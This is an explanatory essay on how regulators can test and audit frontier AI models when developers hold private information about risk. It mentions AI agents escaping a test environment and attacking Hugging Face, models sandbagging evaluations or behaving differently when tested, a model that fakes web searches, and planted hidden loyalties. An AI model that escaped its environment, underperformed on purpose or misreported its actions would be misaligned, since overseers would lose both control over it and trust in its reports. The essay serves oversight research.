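# Testing and auditing frontier AI models when information about their risk is private

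## What do developers know about a model's risk that regulators do not?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each. People use them to write, program, do research and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These abilities can also be used for harm. For example, a model that helps programmers find and fix software flaws can also help intruders find them. Governments have therefore begun to ask how dangerous a given model is.

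Regulators are badly placed to find out what a developer knows about its model's risk, because the developer trained the model, ran the first tests on it and keeps it on servers that it controls. Economists call this situation asymmetric information, and they use *private information* to mean what one party knows and the other cannot observe directly. Testing and auditing are the main ways of narrowing the gap. A test, or evaluation, measures what a model can do or tends to do. In *red teaming*, a common form of testing, people or programs search for inputs that make the model behave dangerously. In an audit, somebody checks a company's claims, records and practices against evidence.

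### What a developer can keep to itself

Companies test a model many times while they build it. Much of what they learn about its performance and safety problems stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Even when companies publish results, outsiders often cannot tell the precise test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes. In November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unpublished results to the news site Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. They said that in tests of unreleased models, keeping control had become difficult and at times impossible. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot readily check their claims.

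A company that knows what data a model was trained on can better guess what the model might be able to do. For example, researchers have shown that filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning about biological threats.

The developer also has versions of the model without safeguards. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests because its developer trained it to refuse them and often added filters. A regulator who tries only the public product does not see what the model can do without that training and those filters. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the state alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes such protections while it trains and experiments. The suit concerns a July 2026 episode in which agents (AI models that act on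 their own over many steps) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

California also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports both figures and cautions that the larger one does not mean 80 successful attacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the company's own inquiry has been extensive and transparent.

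Finally, a developer knows how it plans to use a model. Some of the most capable systems are never released to the public, and companies use them only in-house, for AI research among other things. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. Whether a law covers a system can depend on its computing power, capabilities and uses, but regulators lack the authority to demand those facts until they have established that the law covers it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally.

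Developers have legitimate reasons for much of this secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help people build one. Regulators in other fields also need private information, so drug inspectors enter factories and tax officials read company accounts. Their powers rest on a settled view of what firms must do, and therefore of what the state may see. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) finds no such settled view for AI, and warns that AI firms may manipulate what they share, much as banks tend to game financial regulators' stress tests.

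Outside testers' access still depends heavily on the developers. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get to test the two companies' new models. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to some of its internal material, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. It did so under political pressure and after promising independent assessments in an accord with the White House, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

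### Four situations that look alike

Sometimes the developer has the facts and the law should make it hand them over. If California's allegation about the incident count is correct, the developer knew of more incidents than the public did. When the developer knows the risk and the regulator does not, the remedies work on the developer's motives. The regulator can penalise concealment, reward candour, or send in someone with enough access to check.

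In other cases nobody knows the risk, including the developer. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and they cannot give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. Engineers in older safety-critical industries estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it down into component failures and combining their probabilities, which is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) concludes that such methods have limited use for frontier AI, where more variables interact than current risk models can handle. The July attack is partly such a case. OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face, but the California Attorney General alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs. Fining developers for lying cannot reveal a risk that nobody knows about,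 but better test methods and more testing can. A regulator may want to limit the model's use in the meantime.

Developers and regulators may also interpret the same evidence differently. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to supply information for planning hypothetical attacks, within 12 hours of testing on each, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The GAO conceded that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped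 Plan Attacks During Testing*, but maintained that the chatbots had provided usable information.

More disclosure might settle some of that dispute, since the GAO's report left out the prompts. But two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same transcripts if one compares the chatbot with a search engine and the other compares it with no help at all. They need to agree before the test on what it should measure and which result would change the decision.

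Sometimes a model's own behavior hides its risk, even from its developer. In experiments, models have done worse on evaluations than they do elsewhere, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer may then report a reassuring result in good faith. Penalties for dishonest developers do not address this problem. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*, or find evidence that would hold even if the model were sandbagging.

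What a developer knows about a model's risk depends partly on what it chooses to investigate. A developer that expects bad news can decline to look for it and then truthfully report that it does not know.

### Hidden characteristics and hidden effort

A distinction from the economics of insurance makes that manoeuvre easier to analyse. An insurer cannot see whether a new customer is accident-prone (a *hidden characteristic*) or whether the customer, once insured, still locks the car (*hidden effort*). Hidden characteristics lead to adverse selection, in which insurance sold at a single price attracts high-risk customers and puts off low-risk ones. Hidden effort leads to moral hazard, because people insured against a loss have less reason to prevent it.

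The hidden characteristic of an AI model is how dangerous it is, which economists call its *type*. The hidden effort is how hard the developer searched for danger and how much care it put into the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues see a market prone to adverse selection, in which responsible developers spend more on safety than less cautious ones that make similar claims.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If a regulator could turn away every developer that knows its model is dangerous, the remaining developers would be no more diligent than before, and some would have stayed eligible because they had not looked for dangers. To get developers to make an effort, the regulator must either monitor their work or tie their reward to results that the work improves.

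### Screening, signalling, verification and disclosure

In *screening*, the party that lacks information offers a choice of terms so that people with different private information choose differently. Car insurers can do this with deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Suppose a careful driver has a 2% chance of a crash in a year and a reckless driver has a 20% chance. The insurer takes $100 off the premium of anyone who accepts a $1,000 deductible, which costs the careful driver an average of $20 a year and the reckless driver $200. If neither driver minds risk, only the careful driver accepts, so the insurer learns which driver is which. Economists call this a *separating outcome*. If the discount were $300, both drivers would accept and the insurer would learn nothing, which is a *pooling outcome*.

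In *signalling*, the informed party moves first. A manufacturer that knows its washing machines rarely break down can offer a ten-year warranty at little cost, while a manufacturer of bad machines would lose a lot of money by copying it. This difference in cost makes the warranty persuasive, whereas a slogan would not be, because both manufacturers could afford one. An AI developer that invites a hostile red team into its offices may be signalling in this sense, provided that the invitation would harm the developer much more if its model were dangerous.

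*Verification* means checking a claim against evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word, as when a tax inspector compares a return with bank records. It takes money and access to the evidence, so tax offices audit only a fraction of returns and rely on the threat of an audit to deter misreporting in the rest.

*Disclosure* gives the information to the people who have to decide. A food label, for example, lists sugar and allergens so that shoppers can choose for themselves. This helps only if the manufacturer knows what is in the food and the shopper understands the label, and either condition can fail with frontier models. It also helps if inspectors occasionally check the contents, so in practice disclosure relies on verification.

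Screening and signalling can reveal only what the developer already knows, which is an important limitation for AI. If a regulator offers a choice of terms to a company that has no idea whether its model is dangerous, the regulator learns at most how optimistic the company is.

### How AI policy came to see an information problem

For some years, organisations usually responded to worries about AI by publishing ethical principles, and by 2020 more than 80 had done so. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) objected that outsiders had little way to tell whether a developer lived up to its principles. It asked developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence can support or undermine. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to qualify, but a promise to follow a published protocol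 for handling data could qualify if somebody can inspect the handling.

The paper made ten recommendations. Its institutional proposals were a task force on third-party auditing, red teaming with shared methods, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and more sharing of information about incidents by developers. The software proposals covered audit trails (records of how a system was developed and what it did), research into how models work internally, and tools for protecting privacy. For hardware, the paper called for secure chips, a precise accounting of the computing power behind at least one project, and public funding so that academics could afford to check industry's claims.

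The paper argued in part that companies have a reason to cut corners when they cannot verify each other's caution. It drew a parallel with arms control and cited the proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous, "trust but verify". It also granted that some important claims cannot be verified, and that agencies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. The need to align incentives is a large concession, because most of the ten recommendations help developers that want to prove something and are weaker against those that don't.

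Governments then began to ask for the information itself. Leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and President Biden issued an executive order that included a reporting requirement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) covers both. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, the same year. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and describes auditors' need to obtain information that the audited firm controls as a perennial problem.

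By 2026 it was widely recognized that developers know more about their models' risks than regulators do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these information asymmetries as separate from gaps in scientific understanding, because closing the scientific gaps would not remove the asymmetries. In the same year, Brundage and a new group of colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts with deep access to confidential material verify developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published that November by researchers at and around the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California puts SB 53 into practice.

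*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats regulation as mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead self-interested parties to bring it about. The regulator wants providers that meet the requirements to stay in the market and those that break them to stay out. This is difficult because providers have private information and any finite test gives noisy evidence, so a model that fails on one sample of questions may pass on another.

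### A regulator with an imperfect test

A simple fictional case shows both obstacles. Developers submit models to a regulator for approval. Of these models, 20% are *dangerous*, meaning that their risk is above the level the regulator would allow, and the rest are safe. Each model takes a test and *passes* if its result shows no unacceptable danger. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time (the test's *false-pass rate*), and a safe model passes 90% of the time (its *safe-pass rate*). The regulator knows these three figures and each model's result, but not which models are dangerous. The 20% figure may change if the regulator changes the terms, because developers choose which models to submit.

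A developer with private information knows whether its own model is dangerous. If nobody knows, the developer and the regulator both put the chance that it is dangerous at 20%. They may also disagree after seeing the same pass, because one believes that more models are dangerous or trusts the test less. If a model hides its abilities, the false-pass rate rises above the 30% that the regulator still assumes.

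## When does passing a test tell us anything about risk?

Suppose 1,000 developers each bring one model to the regulator in the example above, and 200 of the models are dangerous. Before the test, the regulator can only put each model's chance of being dangerous at 20%. The test passes 60 of the dangerous models (30%) and 720 of the 800 safe ones (90%). Of the 780 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, or 7.7%. Of the 220 that fail, 140 are dangerous, or 64%.

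This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. If *d* is the share of dangerous models before the test, *f* the false-pass rate and *s* the safe-pass rate, then

probability of danger after a pass = *df* / (*df* + (1 − *d*)*s*)

When *f* equals *s*, they cancel and the formula returns *d*. A pass is therefore informative only if safe and dangerous models pass at different rates, and it is reassuring only if safe models pass more often. The test's length and cost matter only if they change those rates. If every model passes a 10,000-question exam, the regulator's estimate stays at 20%.

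Odds make the arithmetic easier. A 20% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is the false-pass rate divided by the safe-pass rate, here 30/90 or one third. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 12, the same 7.7% as before. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 70/10, or 7, so a failure moves the odds to 7 to 4. A failure shifts the odds more than a pass in this example because only 10% of safe models fail, while 30% of dangerous models pass.

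The likelihood ratio also helps when a developer and a regulator disagree about the risk. After a pass, a developer who thought there was a 5% chance that its model was dangerous should lower that estimate to 1.7%, and a regulator who started at 50% should lower theirs to 25%. Both have cut their odds by two thirds, but they may still disagree about releasing the model. If they disagree about the false-pass rate, somebody has to measure it, because the pass cannot resolve that disagreement.

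Measuring how often a test passes a flawed model requires models with a flaw that the experimenters know about and the testers don't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked directly. An automated investigator then looks for the behaviour, and the share of models in which it fails to find it estimates the false-pass rate. Success varied greatly with the training method, and was higher for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than for those that had learned it from demonstrations. A test could therefore miss, for example, 30% of one kind of dangerous model and 60% of another. It is also unclear how well planted behaviours represent ones that arise by accident.

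### A second test can repeat the first one's mistakes

Suppose the regulator sends the 780 models that passed to a second test with the same two rates. If the errors of the two tests are independent, 18 of the 60 dangerous models and 648 of the 720 safe ones pass again, and the chance that a model that passed both tests is dangerous falls to 18 in 666, or 2.7%. Independence here means that, among dangerous models and among safe ones, whether a model passed the first test doesn't change its chance of passing the second.

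Now suppose that both tests use only English and that the 60 dangerous models misbehave only in Welsh. If the second test repeats all the errors of the first, the same 780 models pass and 7.7% of them are still dangerous. Most real pairs of tests fall between independent errors and identical ones. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the limits when the overlap is unknown. Two checks that each miss 30% of dangerous models may together miss between 0% and 30% of them. They would miss 9% if their errors were independent.

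Testers use language models to grade other models' answers because people cannot read them all, and these graders provide some of the clearest measurements of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been below one if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges, or about 2.2 for these nine.

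Using different models as graders reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten graders is equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two graders that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In one example, a result based on 1,000 votes met the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the votes were treated as independent. These figures come from studies of graders, so they don't apply directly to danger tests. But if the same graders mark both of a regulator's tests, the two results share whatever mistakes the graders make.

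### Whether the result can change the decision

A test result can change a regulator's estimate of risk without changing its decision. A regulator that approves any model with less than a 10% chance of danger can approve after one pass. A regulator with a 5% limit still refuses after one pass and needs two independent passes before it can approve the model.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger | Approve if limit is 10%? | Approve if limit is 5%? |
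|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 800 | 20% | No | No |
| One failure | 140 | 80 | 64% | No | No |
| One pass | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | Yes | No |
| Two passes, independent errors | 18 | 648 | 2.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Two passes, same errors | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | Yes | No |

The most a regulator should pay for a test depends on the stakes of approving a model. Suppose the regulator gains one unit by approving a safe model and loses nine by approving a dangerous one. Approval then breaks even at a 10% chance of danger, because the gain from nine safe models offsets the loss from one dangerous model. Without a test, this regulator refuses all 1,000 models and gains nothing. If it tests each model once, it approves 720 safe models and 60 dangerous ones, gaining 720 units and losing 540. The test is therefore worth 180 units, or 0.18 per model, and the regulator should not pay more than that.

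If approving a dangerous model loses 19 units, the limit is 5%. Approving every model that passes one test would gain 720 units and lose 1,140, so the regulator refuses every model whatever the result, and a single test is worth nothing. Two independent tests are worth 306 units (648 minus 342). But if the second test only repeats the first and the regulator does not realise this, it approves 780 models, believing that 2.7% are dangerous, and ends up 420 units worse off than if it had never tested.

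If the second test also passes 90% of safe models, it has to catch at least 26 of the 60 dangerous ones that got past the first test to bring the figure under 5%. A mediocre test that catches half of all dangerous models would do this if its errors were independent of the first test's. An exact copy of the first test would not, even though the first test is better. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a similar point about panels of AI evaluators, and recommends asking where independent evidence changes a decision instead of counting evaluators.

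The decision is also sensitive to the false-pass rate. For the 10% regulator, one pass is enough for approval only if the true rate is below 40%, so a regulator that assumes 30% has little room for error. All these figures assume that the regulator sees every result, not just the ones a developer chose to show it.

### What a clean record shows about rare failures

So far we have treated each model as either dangerous or safe, but danger is often a matter of frequency. A chatbot might refuse a harmful request almost every time but comply once in several thousand attempts. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would make the result less likely than that, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure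 rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials cannot establish that.

Tighter bounds require many more trials. By the exact formula in *R-BED*, it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million.

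Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters for AI too, because the bound doubles to 6/*n* if graders notice only half of a model's failures.

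Developers' published results of zero failures do not always fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries each. Neither result gives a number of independent trials to use as *n*. A "0%" reported without the number of trials or the rounding rule is even harder to use, because it may be a small failure rate rounded down.

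A clean record also has a likelihood ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many harmless responses it takes to shift the odds, and its figures correspond to comparing a model that does harm on 1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. After 138 clean prompts, the odds that the tester has the worse model are half what they were, and after 458 they are a tenth. Ordinary benchmarks are large enough for this. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. But by the same arithmetic, the better model has only about a 10% chance of giving no harmful responses to 458 prompts, so a regulator that required a clean record would reject about nine in ten such models. If the worse model does harm on one prompt in a million and the better one half as often, halving the odds takes about 1.4 million prompts.

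These counts cover failures that the graders know how to recognise. To estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, statisticians count the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions produced 12 such kinds, the chance that the next session produces a new one is about 1.2% by a classic estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid no matter when the testers decide to stop.

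### Users who search for failures

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use. A thousand ordinary questions are a fair sample of what ordinary users will ask, but not of what someone will type if they want a forbidden answer and keep rewording the request until it works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) finds that attack methods differ in how quickly their success grows with repetition, so the most effective method on a single try may not be the most effective over many.

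A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if the same request is repeated many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the increase may not be real, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge will wrongly flag some when it checks 10,000 answers per request.

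Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs less. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method, called *importance sampling*, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the inside of the model, which regulators often lack. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

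OpenAI researchers have worked on making tests look more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecasts and outcomes correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they beat that assumption on the behaviours that changed most. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual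 rate was 35.2.

Simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise one. A model asked to tell tests from real conversations labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. But the method relies on private conversations. When the researchers used an old public collection of chats instead, as an outsider would have to, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A simulation of a million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

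### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from near misses. If a model refuses a request 999 times and complies once, a single trial will probably record a refusal, but the request is riskier than one that the model would refuse a million times running. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the request's *elicitation probability*. The forecast then takes three steps:

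1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every request in the test set, and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), that spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
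3. Extend the line. A test of 1,000 requests shows how risky a one-in-1,000 request is, and the line predicts the risk of a one-in-100,000 request.

The researchers tried this on Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores. This difference is important because a low forecast makes the model seem safer than it is.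 In most of these experiments, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of conveying the same information.

Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, and the deployment set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts labeled "toxic" to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

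They say this can happen because the scores may not follow a straight line all the way out, or because the test set may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 50,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of containing at least one, so the line will almost always describe only the other prompts. No forecaster can get around this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures do lie on the line. In a toy game where a model had to guard a password, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

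In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. They sample prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, sample more prompts near them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach the worst one in 10,000. They could estimate how often a model produced extremely long responses with as few as 200 queries and no access to its internals. The estimate applies only to the artificial prompts their method generates, and they warn against treating it as the rate in real use.

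### When a red team finds nothing

Red teams search for failures rather than sampling prompts at random, so the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply to a clean report from them. Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search can show where a model fails but not how often. It can still be valuable, because a single reproducible failure may be enough for a regulator to refuse approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low. Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Their findings also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red teaming gives reproducible results at all.

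In the running example, this is a warning about the false-pass rate. Suppose a hurried red team with access only to the public chatbot finds nothing wrong with 80% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. Its clean report lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 17%, which would not change either regulator's decision. A team that missed only 30% of dangerous models, and passed the same share of safe ones, would lower it to 7.3%. Both teams could report that they found no unacceptable danger, so the regulator also needs to know how they searched.

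## When should testing be widened or deepened?

Once a regulator knows how testers searched, it can accept their result or ask for more testing. Testers can widen a test by adding risks, languages or kinds of user. They can also deepen it by using more time, computing power or access to study the same risk. A test's *scope* is the risks it covers and the methods, access and effort it uses. A larger scope costs more, and the deepest tests need things that only the developer can supply, so the regulator has to choose which models to test most deeply.

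### From question sets to human trials

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting scientific figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Testers need only *black-box access*, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and they can rerun the set on every new version. A high score shows that the model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but not whether it could help that person when an experiment goes wrong. The set also covers only the topics its writers thought to include.

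A virologist on an expert red team who gets a vague answer can rephrase the question, spot a step that would fail in a real laboratory, and see whether the model can fix it. Red teams can start with black-box access, but they mainly need specialist labour and time before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

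Many dangerous tasks take a long series of steps. A model that cannot solve one in a single answer may succeed if it can run programs, read the error messages and try again. Testing for this requires a computer environment and a large allowance of *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. If each LAB-Bench question took 1,000 tokens, the whole set would use about 2.4 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues allowed up to 50 million tokens for one attempt at one hacking exercise.

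The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied how much tests with ordinary token limits understate models' ability. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Newer models usually achieved more with large budgets, so a fixed-budget test may understate ability more with each generation.

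More computing power doesn't always help. The same team gained only 0.3 points from larger budgets on a software engineering benchmark, and 0.3 on a medical one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the agents that spent most on a defensive security benchmark did not perform best. Testers can plot success against tokens and raise the budget until the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even then, the plateau may come from time limits or a poor set-up rather than from the model.

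A model may also have an ability that it refuses to use. To test for this, a developer can give testers a *helpful-only* version, which was never trained to refuse. It can also let them *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on data they choose. The results indicate what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as *grey-box access*, along with seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With *white-box access*, testers can also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, which may uncover abilities that prompting misses.

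The main drawback of this access is the security risk. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site. But Brundage and colleagues note that deep access is still rare.

These tests still don't measure how much the model adds to what people could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and for rarely comparing the model's help with ordinary web search. Anthropic also criticised the GAO's attack-planning tests for lacking this comparison. In a *human uplift trial*, one group uses the model and another uses only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do on a task that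 stands in for the dangerous one.

Uplift trials are expensive because they need many people. If 20% of participants succeed with a search engine and 30% with the model, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which task they attempt.

### What happens if only failures lead to deeper tests

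The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that researchers designing uplift studies could learn from drug testing, where studies become more realistic in stages and a drug has to pass each stage to reach the next. Under some proposals for AI, a model instead gets a deeper test only if a simpler one indicates possible danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, recommends starting with benchmarks and moving to in-depth red teaming if the score suggests a high potential for misuse.

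In the running example, this rule sends the 220 models that failed (22%) to the deeper test. The 60 dangerous models that passed (6% of the total) never take it, so even a perfect deeper test would leave them approved. It would only clear the 80 safe models that failed by mistake. If the deeper test also wrongly cleared 10% of the 140 dangerous models it examined, the regulator would approve 74 dangerous models, compared with 60 if it had refused every model that failed.

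A more sensitive first test helps much more. Suppose it flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. Then 190 dangerous and 320 safe models, 51% of the total, go on to the deeper test. The first test misses only 10 dangerous models, or 1% of the total. It would be harsh as a final test because it would reject 320 safe models, but as a first step it only sends them for more testing.

The regulator may not need a new test to achieve this, because it can lower the score that triggers an alarm. *Safety buffers* work in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes setting the alarm to go off a certain amount of computing power or number of months before a model reaches the dangerous level.

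Another option is to randomly select some of the models that passed and test them more deeply. The table compares these rules, assuming that the deeper test is equally accurate whatever the result of the first test.

| Which models get the deeper test | Deeper tests | Dangerous models approved if the deeper test is perfect | Dangerous models approved if it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the regulator refuses every failure | 0 | 60 | 60 |
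| Failures only | 220 | 60 | 74 |
| Failures and a random 10% of passes | 298 | 54 | 69 |
| All that a more sensitive first test flags | 510 | 10 | 29 |
| All models | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |

Random selection is an inefficient way to catch dangerous models. A regulator that ran 510 deeper tests, 290 of them on randomly chosen models that had passed the first test, would miss about 38 dangerous models even if the deeper test were perfect. With the more sensitive first test, it would miss 10 using the same number of deeper tests.

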